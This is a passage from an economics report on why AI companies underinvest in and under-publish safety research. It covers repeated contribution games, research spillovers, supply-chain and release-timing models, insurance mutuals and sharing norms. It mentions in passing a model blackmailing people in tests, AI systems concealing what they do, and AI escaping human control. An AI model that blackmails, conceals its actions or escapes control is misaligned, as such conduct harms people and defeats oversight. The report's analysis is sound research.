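Some firms may be less patient than others. A start-up that may not survive the year could have a discount factor of 0.4, too low for it to contribute 10. If the other two firms contribute 10 each, the start-up will contribute up to 8, because it saves less by cheating when its contribution is smaller. The others then get 14 each instead of 15, and need a discount factor of at least 0.56 to keep contributing. The start-up would not contribute under an agreement that required equal contributions.

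Contributions are harder to sustain when firms know which round is the last than when they are uncertain. If all three firms know that the game ends after year ten, nobody contributes that year, because nobody can be punished afterward. Since nobody will contribute in year ten anyway, a firm loses nothing by cheating in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Fudenberg and Maskin note that in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, even though people often cooperate in long games that do end.

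One explanation is doubt about the other players. Suppose a firm sees some chance that both competitors will follow the trigger strategy to the very end, even in year ten when it doesn't pay, and expects them to contribute nothing otherwise. Contributing in year one costs the firm 5. If the competitors do follow the strategy, the firm can contribute with them until year nine and then keep its budget in year ten. Compared with no cooperation, this earns it 5 extra in each of years two to nine and 10 extra in year ten, for a total of 50. Without discounting, a 10 percent chance of this is enough to justify the initial 5. A few firms with a reputation for keeping their commitments even when it doesn't pay could therefore make cooperation worthwhile for more calculating firms.

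Klumpp (2010), in *Finitely Repeated Voluntary Provision of a Public Good*, offers another explanation. Players who get a small non-material benefit from contributing, or who are satisfied with a payoff that is good enough, may contribute heavily until shortly before the end and then stop abruptly. Laboratory groups behave somewhat like this. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, found that contributions fell as a known end approached and held up better when a die roll after each round determined whether the game continued.

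### Whether firms would carry out the threat

A trigger strategy deters cheating only if firms believe that the others will stop contributing in response. In the three-firm game, each firm has a reason to stop once it expects the others to, but all three then get 10 instead of 15. They would do better to forgive the cheater and start again. If a firm foresees this, the threat no longer deters it from cheating.

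Ending safety research to punish a cheater especially harms the firms that do it. They lose findings they wanted for their own products, and they may face a higher risk of a disaster that harms the whole industry. Firms that get private returns from research will also keep doing some of it, which limits how much the punishment can hurt the cheater.

Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the players would not all prefer to abandon its punishments when the time came. For the three firms, such an agreement could require a cheater to make amends. The cheater contributes 10 for one round while the other two keep their budgets, and then all three contribute again. During the punishment, the other two each get 10 + 5 = 15, as much as under full cooperation, so they no longer lose by punishing and have no reason to waive it. The cheater gets only 5. It accepts this if its discount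 factor is at least 0.5, the same threshold as before, because refusing would gain it 5 now but lose it 10 in the next round, when it would face the same demand again.

*Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* proves that two patient players who can renegotiate can still sustain any outcome the folk theorem allows, by using punishments that benefit the punisher. The result contradicts an economist's conjecture that such players would never cooperate.

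This is harder for larger groups. With five firms and a return of 0.5, four of them would get 15 each while the cheater made amends, compared with 25 under full cooperation, so all four would rather forgive. In general, the punishers lose nothing by punishing only if the number of firms is no more than 1 + 1/*m*, which is 3 when *m* = 0.5 and 201 when *m* = 0.005. *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1999) finds a similar range for agreements between countries that no outside authority enforces. Only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but depending on the problem, "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200.

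A high return per firm from safety research lowers the patience that the trigger strategy requires, but it also means that firms lose more by stopping and are more tempted to forgive a firm that free-rides. So the more valuable the research, the less the firms can rely on a threat to end all of it.

Diminishing returns give the firms a better punishment. In the logarithmic model, any split of 6 units is an equilibrium of a single round, so the others can leave the cheater to fund all 6. The cheater then gets 6 ln(6) − 6 ≈ 4.75 per round and the others get 10.75, which is only 0.59 less than at the joint optimum. If the firms can coordinate on this punishment, the threshold for the joint optimum falls from 0.58 to 0.35. Coordination may be difficult because the firm that has just cheated must believe that nobody else will fund the research.

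### Withholding findings from one firm

Firms can instead keep doing research and share it with only some competitors. Research shared this way is a club good, and the group can expel a member who cheats.

Suppose five firms each have an endowment of 10 and the return is 0.5. If all contribute, each gets 25. If one cheats and the other four exclude it but keep sharing among themselves, those four each get 4 × 0.5 × 10 = 20, still twice their endowment. The excluded firm gets 10, the same as if all research stopped. Exclusion therefore deters cheating as strongly as ending all research, but each punisher loses 5 per round instead of 15.

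The remaining four firms must still be willing to cooperate without the fifth. Four firms need a discount factor of at least 0.33, while five need only 0.25. At 0.3, the five could cooperate until someone cheated, but the other four could not continue afterwards. In a group of three, the two firms left after an exclusion would gain nothing by cooperating, because each would get 10 from sharing, the same as from keeping its budget. The four also have some reason to readmit the cheater, since each of them gets 25 when the fifth firm contributes and 20 when it doesn't, and an expelled firm could use this to argue for its return while promising to contribute.

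Exclusion also requires secrecy, so it is hard to combine with publication. An excluded firm loses much less if it can read the group's papers, hire its researchers or get the findings from a member. If it can still obtain half the value of the group's research, perhaps because the group publishes everything after a delay, it gets 20 per round outside the group, and the discount factor needed to deter cheating rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If it can obtain three quarters, it gets 25, as much as a contributing member, and the threat of exclusion no longer deters cheating. But a group that blocks this access also shuts out universities and smaller developers that have done nothing wrong.

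The group also cannot take back findings it has already shared, so it can punish a cheater only by withholding new ones. This threat works only while new findings remain valuable. If the stakes shrink by a fifth each round because the field is maturing, a discount factor of 0.6 has the same effect as one of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is too low to sustain cooperation in the three-firm game. If the stakes grow by a quarter each round, firms with a discount factor of 0.45 can cooperate, because 0.45 × 1.25 ≈ 0.56.

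### Research that accumulates

So far each round has started afresh, but safety findings build on one another and remain useful for years. A firm cares about the whole stock of knowledge, and because that stock lasts, the firm has a new reason to wait.

Suppose that three firms want to keep the stock at 6 units and that a fifth of it becomes outdated each year. Normally they add 1.2 units a year between them, or 0.4 each. If one firm adds an extra unit this year, the stock rises to 7 and then falls to 5.6, so next year the three together need to add only 0.4 units instead of 1.2. Two thirds of that 0.8-unit saving goes to the other firms. A firm that contributes more now therefore leads its competitors to contribute less later.

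Fershtman and Nitzan analysed this effect in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* (1991) and found that free-riding gets worse when contributors respond to the accumulated total, because each can free-ride on future contributions as well as current ones. Under a trigger strategy, firms respond to a shortfall in past contributions by cutting their own, whereas here they make up the shortfall. Information about past research can therefore support cooperation or undermine it, depending on how firms react.

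Accumulation can also help, because it lets firms contribute in small steps. If a firm pays its full share in advance, the others may not pay theirs. If the firms take turns paying small amounts, none risks much at a time. Marx and Matthews showed in 2000 that several rounds of contributions can achieve what a single round cannot. When the number of rounds is limited, this requires the project's value to jump on completion, as with a shared testing facility that is useless until it is finished. With unlimited rounds, patient contributors can come close to the efficient total without such a jump.

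For example, suppose the research agenda is finite, each of the three firms can usefully contribute 10 units in total, and each unit returns 0.5 to every firm over the life of the finding. If the firms are supposed to contribute everything in the first round, each will cheat, because the others will have no later research to withhold. Suppose instead that they contribute in steps, and all stop if one firm misses a step. A firm saves half the size of a step by skipping it, and gains half the size of each later step that every firm takes. It will therefore keep contributing as long as the discounted sum of the remaining steps is at least as large as the current step.

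With a discount factor of 0.8, this holds if each contribution is at least 62.5 percent of the one before. The firms can each contribute 3.75 units in the first round, then 2.34, then 1.46, and so on. After five rounds they have contributed about 90 percent of the total. They never quite reach the full total, because no later contributions would follow the last one to discourage cheating. Less patient firms would need to start with a smaller contribution and reduce it more slowly. A joint research programme might therefore do better to release findings and funding in instalments than all at once.

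Contributions in that example still depend on trigger strategies. *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2014) shows that a lasting stock can help even without them. In its model, people look only at the current stock when they decide how much to contribute, so nobody punishes past behaviour. If contributors can withdraw what they or others have put in, many long-run levels are possible, and they are inefficient. If they can't withdraw anything and the stock wears out very slowly, the possible levels converge to a single one, which approaches the efficient level as people become more patient.

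Battaglini and colleagues explain the difference by people's fear that if they contribute, others will contribute less or later withdraw what was added. When investment is irreversible, others can at worst contribute nothing, so the stock can fall only as fast as it wears out, which makes adding to it safer. *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (2016) reports a laboratory test in which groups accumulated more when contributions were irreversible, though still less than the efficient amount.

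Published findings are irreversible in this sense, but a company can cut its research capacity as soon as next month by moving safety researchers to product work or giving their computing power to another team. A promise to maintain a large safety department therefore gives competitors less assurance than the papers the company has already published. The theory also requires findings to stay useful. If a new kind of model makes an interpretability method useless within two years, the stock of findings loses value quickly, and irreversibility no longer rules out the less efficient outcomes.

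## Theory of spillovers: how a rival's gain changes investment

A spillover is the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches another firm without payment. So far, we have assumed that a firm loses nothing when a competitor uses its findings. But AI companies sell similar products, so a firm may lose some of its customers if its findings make a rival's product cheaper or more reliable. Whether spillovers discourage research depends on what rivals can do with the findings.

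### The two-stage model

The standard analysis is d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). It models two firms that sell the same product. Each firm chooses how much cost-cutting research to do, then learns the other's choice and decides how much to produce. For an AI company, the research might prevent chatbot errors that lead to refunds and complaints, and so lower the cost of serving each customer.

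The model has three parts:

- The price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the two firms' total output.
- Firm *i*'s cost per unit of output is *A* − *x*ᵢ − *Bx*ⱼ, where *x*ᵢ is its own research, *x*ⱼ is its rival's and *B* is the spillover, between 0 and 1.
- Research costs *γx*ᵢ²/2, so each extra unit of research costs more than the one before.

The spillover is fixed here, although in practice a firm can influence it by deciding what to publish.

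To solve the model, start with output. Given the research both firms have done, firm *i* produces

*q*ᵢ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − *B*)*x*ᵢ + (2*B* − 1)*x*ⱼ] / (3*b*),

and earns *bq*ᵢ² before paying for its research. Each firm then does research until another unit would cost as much as it adds to these earnings. If the firms choose separately, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − *B*) / [4.5*bγ* − (2 − *B*)(1 + *B*)].

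If they choose research jointly, to maximise their combined profit, but still compete on output, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + *B*) / [4.5*bγ* − (1 + *B*)²].

The table gives the results when *a* − *A* = 10, *b* = 1 and *γ* = 2.

| Spillover *B* | Research per firm, separate choice | Research per firm, joint choice | Profit per firm, separate choice | Profit per firm, joint choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
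| 0 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 10.20 | 12.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 14.81 | 14.81 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 16.16 | 17.36 |

Firms do more research when they choose it jointly than when they choose separately only if *B* is above one half. An extra unit of one firm's research changes its rival's output by (2*B* − 1)/(3*b*), which combines two effects. The research lowers the firm's own cost, so it sells more and takes customers from its rival. Economists call profit gained at a rival's expense business stealing. The research also lowers the rival's cost by *B*, which helps the rival compete. The two effects cancel out at *B* = 0.5. Firms that choose jointly take the net effect on the rival into account, so they do more research when *B* is above 0.5 and it helps the rival, and less when *B* is below 0.5 and it harms the rival.

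With no spillover, business stealing can leave both firms worse off. If neither did any research, each would earn 11.11. When they choose separately, each does 2.86 units and earns only 10.20, because both cut their costs to take customers from the other and neither gains market share. Customers benefit, though, because total output rises from 6.67 to 8.57 and the price falls. The best level of research for customers and firms together would be 3.33 units per firm, so the firms still do too little.

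The threshold of one half applies to identical products. Tsoy's model of AI safety investment uses a similar kind of competition, but its products are only partial substitutes. Adding spillovers to Tsoy's demand equations gives a threshold of half the degree of substitutability, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. If two AI products have a substitutability of 0.5, joint choice raises research once *B* exceeds 0.25. The number of firms doesn't affect the threshold.

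Spillovers also vary with the kind of research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in an erratum to their paper, expected more spillovers from generic, early-stage research than from the development of a specific product. On that reasoning, choosing research levels jointly is more likely to increase work on general alignment methods than work on tuning one company's chatbot.

### Research that lowers a shared hazard

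A shared hazard is a risk of a disaster that would harm every firm, whichever firm caused it. When a firm's research reduces such a risk, some of what benefits its rival also benefits the firm.

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model can be extended to include a shared hazard, which the original lacks. Suppose that an accident involving either firm's system would harm both firms, and that each unit of improvement in either system lowers each firm's expected loss by *h*. A unit of research improves the firm's own system by one unit and its rival's by *B* units, so the firm gains *h* from its own greater safety and *hB* from its rival's, for a total of *h*(1 + *B*).

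If this is the only benefit and research costs the same as before, a firm choosing separately does *h*(1 + *B*)/2 units. Because the hazard is shared, the firm wants its rival to use what it finds and no longer fears helping a competitor. Spillovers therefore encourage research, and at *B* = 0.8 the firm does 80 percent more than at *B* = 0. But it still has an incentive to free-ride. It ignores the rival's equal gain, so it does only half as much research as the firms would choose jointly.

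Many findings would both cut costs and reduce a shared hazard. The next table combines the two benefits, using the same numbers as before.

| Value of *h* | *B* = 0, separate | *B* = 0, joint | *B* = 0.8, separate | *B* = 0.8, joint |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.38 | 2.94 | 5.94 |
| 3 | 4.79 | 4.63 | 5.31 | 11.56 |

When *h* = 1, firms choosing jointly do more research than firms choosing separately once the spillover exceeds about 0.3, down from 0.5. When *h* = 3, a firm acting alone does more research if most of the benefit reaches its rival than if none does. The table assumes that each unit of research reduces the hazard by the same amount. With diminishing returns, a firm would also do less research when its rival did more, as in the single-round model.

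A method that prevents billing errors probably has a small *h*, since a rival's billing errors do a company little harm. A method that stops AI systems from escaping human control would have a large one. Damage to the industry's reputation falls between these. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a public backlash followed the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, and regulators turned against the whole industry in each country. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had nothing to do with Fukushima.

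A rival's accident could instead help a firm, if frightened customers switch to its product. The firm would then be worse off when its rival is safer, and would have more reason to keep its findings private. Customers are more likely to switch if they can tell the safe developer from the unsafe one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that people often know more about an industry's reputation than about the quality of a particular firm's product, which makes it more likely that one firm's accident will hurt the others too. No catastrophic AI accident had occurred when the paper was written, so its evidence comes from other industries.

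### Absorptive capacity

The models above let a firm use its rival's research without doing any of its own. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal questioned that assumption in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). They argued that research has two functions, since it produces new findings and also helps a firm to recognise, understand and apply findings made elsewhere. They called this second ability absorptive capacity. In their model, a firm's knowledge is

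own research + absorptive capacity × (spillovers from rivals + knowledge from outside the industry).

Absorptive capacity lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the firm's own research. Outside knowledge includes the work of universities.

Suppose a competitor publishes interpretability findings that would be worth 10 to a firm that could use them fully. Without any interpretability researchers, the firm can capture a fifth of that value. With a small team it can capture four fifths, so the team is worth 6 even if it never discovers anything. If the team costs 4, the firm will hire it. If the competitor had published only half as much, the team would be worth 3 and the firm would not hire it.

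More spillovers can therefore increase a firm's research, contrary to the free-riding prediction. The effect should be strongest where findings are hard to apply. Using a list of dangerous prompts takes little expertise, but applying a method that depends on reading a model's internal activity may require specialists and months of adaptation. Small developers may therefore get less from open research than the term "public good" suggests.

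Absorptive capacity doesn't eliminate free-riding, however. A firm might build a team just large enough to follow its competitors' work and still leave the expensive experiments to them. If every firm did this, there would be little new research to absorb. A company may therefore spend a good deal of its safety research budget mainly to keep up with what others have found.

### Safety along the AI supply chain

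Tsoy's model, published in October 2026, covers a language-model provider and the competing downstream firms that build on it. The provider's investment in safety training benefits all of these firms, while a downstream firm's own investment benefits only that firm. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms then decide how much additional training to do and, finally, compete for customers. Only the downstream firms pay for accidents.

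Among the downstream firms, the spillover is zero and business stealing dominates. A safer model lowers a firm's costs and lets it take sales from the others. With five firms whose products have a substitutability of 0.5, a fall in one firm's unit cost raises its own profit 2.33 times as much as it raises the industry's. If accident costs are also inversely proportional to the amount of safety data a firm has, each firm ends up with about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximise industry profit.

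This excess is relative to the level that would maximize industry profit, which is a low standard for safety. Tsoy also calculates the level that would be best for firms and customers together, although without directly counting the harm that accidents do to customers. In the five-firm example, that level is slightly above what the firms choose. More competition does not always make products safer, because an additional competitor leaves each firm with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training, so each aims for a lower level of safety.

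The provider's underinvestment can be large. Suppose it has equal bargaining power with each firm and charges a flat subscription, so it captures half of what its training is worth to the firms. Suppose also that its general-purpose data transfers imperfectly, so 100 of its examples are worth 10 of a firm's own. If the downstream firms still do some training themselves, the provider collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The firms as a group would pay for more data, but each negotiates its fee separately.

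In that situation each firm trains its model to the level of safety it wants, so it does less when the provider does more and makes up the difference when the provider does less. The provider's underinvestment therefore doesn't make the products less safe, but it is wasteful, because five firms separately pay for work that one provider could have done for all of them. More training by the provider raises total safety only once the provider does so much that the firms stop training altogether. Until then, a subsidy to the provider mostly replaces the firms' spending, while a subsidy to the firms makes their products safer.

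Tsoy's model of safety effort has one provider and identical downstream firms. He does not consider whether competing providers would pay for research they can all use, but the reason his provider underinvests would apply to them too, since a developer can rarely charge competitors for what they learn from its papers.

### Learning from a rival's release

Knowledge can also spread without being published. If one company releases a new kind of AI system and it proves unsafe, competitors with similar systems learn something about their own. In *AI Safety and Competition* (May 2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci model how this affects the timing of releases by two firms over two periods. Each firm can release its system immediately, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. A release reveals whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after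 the first period. Tests never flag a safe system, but they miss some unsafe ones. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later.

Suppose the two systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 60 percent chance that they are unsafe. A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system and loses 1 from an unsafe one. Firms that release together share the gain or loss. In the table, a weak first-mover advantage means that the early firm keeps 60 percent of the market and tests catch 75 percent of unsafe systems. With a strong advantage, both figures are 90 percent.

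| Firm | Rival | Firm's payoff, weak advantage | Firm's payoff, strong advantage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Releases | Releases | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Waits | Releases | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Releases | Waits | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Waits | Waits | 0.07 | 0.14 |

When the advantage is weak, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival releases, the firm learns whether its own system is safe without releasing it. Both therefore try to free-ride on the other's experiment by waiting, and each gets 0.07, although each would get 0.10 if both released. When the advantage is strong, each firm does better by releasing, so both rush and get 0.10 instead of the 0.14 they would get if both waited.

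Choi and colleagues find the same two problems when the systems are less alike. In the cases they analyse in most detail, firms tend to rush when the risk is moderate and to wait for each other when it is higher. When the risk is very high, neither firm releases early and competition makes no difference. Greater similarity generally makes both problems worse. It strengthens the incentive to learn from a rival, but it also raises the chance that both systems will turn out to be safe, in which case an early lead is worth more.

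The payoffs above count only the harm that a firm must pay for, so waiting may benefit everyone else even though the firms lose by it. Choi and colleagues find that neither firm should release early if an unsafe system would do enough damage to society and the two periods matter about equally. In that case, two firms that wait in order to free-ride on each other would be doing what is best for the public.

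The model leaves out investment in safety, so it doesn't show how much research firms would do, but it can be extended to show what one kind of safety research is worth. Suppose the firms shared their test results before the second period and their tests missed problems independently. Two tests that each catch 75 percent of unsafe systems would together catch about 94 percent. If both firms waited, each would then get 0.18 with a weak first-mover advantage and 0.20 with a strong one. A firm that expected its rival to wait would wait too, even with a strong advantage. It would still rush if it expected its rival to rush, so sharing results makes waiting possible but doesn't guarantee it.

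### Ways to internalise spillovers

Internalising a spillover means making whoever decides on research take account of what others gain from it. One way to do this is a joint research venture, in which competitors plan research together but still compete for customers. The numerical example shows why they should also share their findings. Suppose the spillover is initially 0.2 and full sharing would raise it to 1.

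| Arrangement | Research per firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Profit per firm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate choice, little sharing | 2.63 | 3.16 | 12.31 |
| Joint choice, little sharing | 1.59 | 1.90 | 13.23 |
| Separate choice, full sharing | 1.43 | 2.86 | 16.33 |
| Joint choice, full sharing | 4.00 | 8.00 | 20.00 |

Joint planning without sharing raises profits by reducing competition in research, but costs fall less than before. Costs also fall less under a rule that only forces firms to share, because each firm does much less research when its rival gets the full benefit. Costs fall most when firms both plan jointly and share. A regulator assessing a proposed venture would therefore need to know how much its members will actually share.

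The members must also keep to the agreement. At *B* = 0.8, it requires each firm to do 3.13 units of research, and each earns 17.36. A firm that secretly does only 1.88 earns 18.65. If its rival discovers this and both return to choosing separately, they earn 16.16 each from then on. The threat of this loss deters cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.52, so repeated interaction could sustain the venture between reasonably patient firms even without an enforceable contract.

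Firms that also coordinated their output would do still more research, because with less competition they keep more of the benefit. At *B* = 0.8, each would do 3.78 units. But total output would be 8.40, compared with 10.42 under joint research alone, and customers would pay more. With small spillovers, fully coordinated firms would do less research than firms that choose everything separately. The original paper ranked full coordination second only to the social optimum for research in that case, but the erratum gave second place to firms that choose separately.

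For catastrophic risks, fewer competitors may sometimes be better. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies competing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Mergers and binding commitments can sometimes help. However, this argument concerns the balance between speed and safety, and it doesn't imply that a merged company would share what it learned with outsiders.

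*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, proposes using insurance instead. Its author, Cristian Trout, would require a few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more in cover against specified catastrophes, and would forbid them to insure through their own subsidiaries. He hopes they would then form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, the government could make commercial insurers provide the cover through a joint pool, probably at a higher price and with less spending on research.

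A mutual insurer would act as a joint research venture because it pays for accidents at every member firm. Suppose a research project costs 5 and would reduce one firm's expected accident losses by 4 and its rival's by 3.2. Neither firm would fund it alone. A mutual that covers both would save 7.2, so it would fund the project. If the members split the cost and savings equally, each would pay 2.5 and save 3.6. The insurer has no stake in which member wins more customers, so business stealing doesn't affect its decision.

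The mutual has to fund the research itself for this to work. If it only pooled losses and left research to its members, a firm that did the project would keep 3.6 of the savings instead of 4, and would have even less reason to pay for it. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. Premiums that reflect each firm's precautions would reduce the problem, but Trout acknowledges insurers would find the risks of frontier AI hard to price. Most of the necessary expertise is inside the AI companies, and he suggests they could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done.

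Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund his research. He supports his case with evidence from other industries, where nearly all the best-known examples of insurers reducing harm involve mutuals. These examples don't show how often mutuals fail, but a plausible explanation for the pattern is that the policyholders who pay for prevention also own the savings. He does not expect an insurer to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' existing products. This excludes some of the exploratory research that firms are least likely to fund themselves.

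The insurer's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a company is liable only if it took too little care, which courts often judge by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covers the whole industry might avoid research that would raise the standard for all its members. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the insurer saves money only by preventing accidents.

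## Theory of publication: when a firm gives its findings away

A firm that has made a safety finding can post it online, pass it to a few competitors or keep it secret. The spillover, which was fixed in the previous models, is therefore partly the firm's choice. By the time the firm chooses, it has already paid for the research, so its decision depends only on what it gains and loses by publishing.

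### The decision for a single finding

Publication can benefit a firm in several ways. Competitors may apply the finding, which lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt the publisher too, and they may publish something useful in return. The firm may also earn credit with customers and regulators, and find it easier to recruit researchers who want their work to be read. On the other side are the business it loses when competitors' products improve and the cost of writing up the work. The firm gains by publishing if

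shared hazard removed + credit and recruitment + reciprocity > business lost + cost of writing up.

Suppose that one of three firms has found a way to detect when a model is concealing what it is doing. The figures are invented:

- If a competitor uses the method, the chance of a disaster at that competitor falls by 0.1 percentage points. A disaster would cost the publisher $3 billion, so the firm gains $3 million per competitor, or $6 million in total.
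- Credit and easier recruitment are worth $3 million.
- There is a 20 percent chance that a competitor responds by releasing a finding worth $10 million that it would otherwise have kept, which adds $2 million.
- The firm loses $4 million of business to each competitor, or $8 million in total.
- Writing up the method takes $1 million of staff time.

The firm gains $2 million by publishing. Changing one figure at a time can reverse the decision.

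| Situation ($ million) | Hazard removed | Credit and recruitment | Reciprocity | Business lost | Writing up | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 6 | 3 | 2 | −8 | −1 | 2 |
| Method prevents only everyday errors | 0 | 3 | 2 | −8 | −1 | −4 |
| Competitors sell closer substitutes | 6 | 3 | 2 | −12 | −1 | −2 |
| Competitors never reciprocate | 6 | 3 | 0 | −8 | −1 | 0 |
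| Paper exposes an embarrassing flaw | 6 | −1 | 2 | −8 | −1 | −2 |

With the other figures as in the original example, the firm publishes if it would lose less than $5 million to each competitor. That loss depends on how similar the products are. In Tsoy's model, a firm's profit rises with its competitors' costs, and rises faster when the products are close substitutes. Suppose three firms each have a unit cost of 0.5, where 1 is the most any customer would pay, and one finds a way to cut its cost to 0.4. If it publishes and the others catch up, its profit before fees to the model provider falls by 3 percent at a substitutability of 0.1, by 19 percent at 0.5 and by 38 percent at 0.9. A chatbot company could therefore share a finding with a robotics company and lose little profit.

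The prospect of reciprocity gives a firm a reason to publish only if publishing changes what its competitors do. It gives no such reason if a competitor would have published anyway or never will. Under trigger strategies, competitors keep publishing only if the firm does, so its choice affects theirs. This doesn't work in a known final round, because competitors have no later round in which to respond.

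Publishing safety research can bring a firm blame rather than credit. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum essay about why AI companies might withhold safety work, suggests that a company may not want to draw attention to a problem it hasn't solved. The company may also hide a method that is too expensive to use in its own products, because publishing it would invite criticism for not using it. A commenter on the essay recalled news articles that vilified Anthropic's model Claude after the company reported that the model had blackmailed people in tests.

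The cost of writing up matters most for small findings. If a finding has one tenth of the original benefits and business loss, publication brings $0.3 million before the cost of writing up, so a $1 million paper isn't worthwhile but a short research note costing $0.1 million is. The forum essay recommends such notes and suggests that time pressure and modest engineering improvements probably explain most of the safety work that companies leave unpublished.

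A firm can also delay publication. Suppose that competitors would discover the method themselves in two years, and that the hazard reduction and the lost business both build up evenly until then. Waiting a year halves both and raises the firm's net gain from $2 million to $3 million, if it still gets the credit and the reciprocity. A one-in-three chance of losing the $3 million in credit and recruitment to a competitor that publishes first would cancel that $1 million increase. Findings may also leak in the meantime. A former OpenAI employee told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to spread informally.

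None of these sums includes harm to outsiders. If a disaster would cost the public $20 billion, publication is worth $40 million to the public whenever both competitors apply the method. A firm that gave this benefit a weight of one tenth would add $4 million to the value it places on publishing, enough to make it publish even when competitors sell closer substitutes. Some AI companies have a legal reason to give the public benefit some weight. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that as a public benefit corporation it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That obligation doesn't specify the weights, so it doesn't determine whether the company should publish any particular finding.

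### Publication and the incentive to do more research

If the method for detecting concealment cost $11 million to develop, publishing it saves two competitors that want it from spending $11 million each to repeat the work. But compulsory sharing can discourage new research, as in the two-stage model. Suppose the method is worth $12 million to the firm if kept secret, but only $10 million if published, because competitors sell close substitutes. The firm will then pay $11 million to develop the method only if it is allowed to keep it secret.

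For a single firm, the option to publish never lowers the return to research, because the firm publishes only when it gains from doing so. In the original example, the option raises the method's value from $12 million to $14 million. The reduction in research comes from compulsory publication and from competitors that run fewer experiments because they expect to read the results.

An article in Nautilus describes a similar conflict between universities and industry. Companies can profit from academic findings, while academics often cannot learn from companies. Its author favours some requirement for industry to share its research, but recognises that businesses often fund research because they can keep the profits. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises the idea of a legal duty to publish safety research and warns that companies might respond by relabelling the work as capability research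 or by doing less of it. It also suggests tax breaks for companies that lose money by publishing. In the example, a firm that must publish would do the research if it received a subsidy of just over $1 million.

Duplication isn't entirely wasteful, because a firm that has to build its own safety team also gains absorptive capacity. That would justify some overlap, but hardly three complete repetitions of an expensive experiment.

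### Sharing as a contract between competitors

Scientists also compete, yet most share their results. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "communism" for the norm that findings belong to the whole community. Philosophers of science have tried to explain the norm without assuming that scientists are generous, and their models suggest when competing firms might share too.

Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, considers research programmes racing to make the same discovery under the priority rule, which gives all the credit to whoever makes it first. A programme may never make the discovery, so the race matters only if both programmes would eventually succeed. Sharing information might raise every programme's chance of success, bring its likely date of success forward by the same amount, or speed every programme up by the same factor. Strevens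 shows that none of these changes alters the odds of being first when both would succeed.

Suppose two equal programmes each have a 50 percent chance of success, and receiving the other's information raises this to 70 percent. Without sharing, a programme gets the credit if it alone succeeds (25 percent) or if both succeed and it comes first (half of 25 percent), so its chance of getting the credit is 37.5 percent. If both share, that chance rises to 45.5 percent (21 + 24.5), and the chance that neither programme makes the discovery falls from 25 to 9 percent.

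| Other programme | Chance of credit from sharing | Chance of credit from withholding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shares | 45.5% | 52.5% |
| Withholds | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Both gain from mutual sharing, but each does better by receiving information and giving none. The table gives both equal odds of being first in every case, but one-sided sharing would also make the recipient faster, which strengthens the temptation to withhold. Strevens concludes that scientists have reason to accept a social contract that enforces sharing. Repeated races could replace enforcement. With these figures, a threat to stop sharing for good deters withholding if the discount factor is at least (52.5 − 45.5)/(52.5 − 37.5) ≈ 0.47.

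The argument is weaker when sharing helps one programme more than another. Suppose a leader has an 80 percent chance of success and a follower has a 30 percent chance, and the leader comes first in four fifths of the races in which both would succeed. The leader then wins the credit 75 percent of the time. Suppose sharing raises their chances of success to 95 and 50 percent. If the leader still came first in four fifths of the races in which both would succeed, it would win the credit 86 percent of the time. But if the follower caught up enough to come first in half of them, the leader would win the credit only 71 percent of the time and would refuse to share.

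Strevens's result also shows only that sharing everything is better than sharing nothing. A contract that required stronger programmes to share more, or one that required equal exchanges of information, might be better than either. He doubts such contracts are practical, because the parties would have to agree on a unit of information.

### Credit for intermediate results

In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Heesen (2017) argues that scientists often need no contract to share their findings, because a large discovery usually consists of smaller ones that they can publish separately. In his model, several scientists work through the stages of a project in order, and only the first to publish a stage gets credit for it. A scientist who finishes a stage can publish it and claim credit for it and any earlier unpublished stages, or keep it secret and start on the next stage before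 the others.

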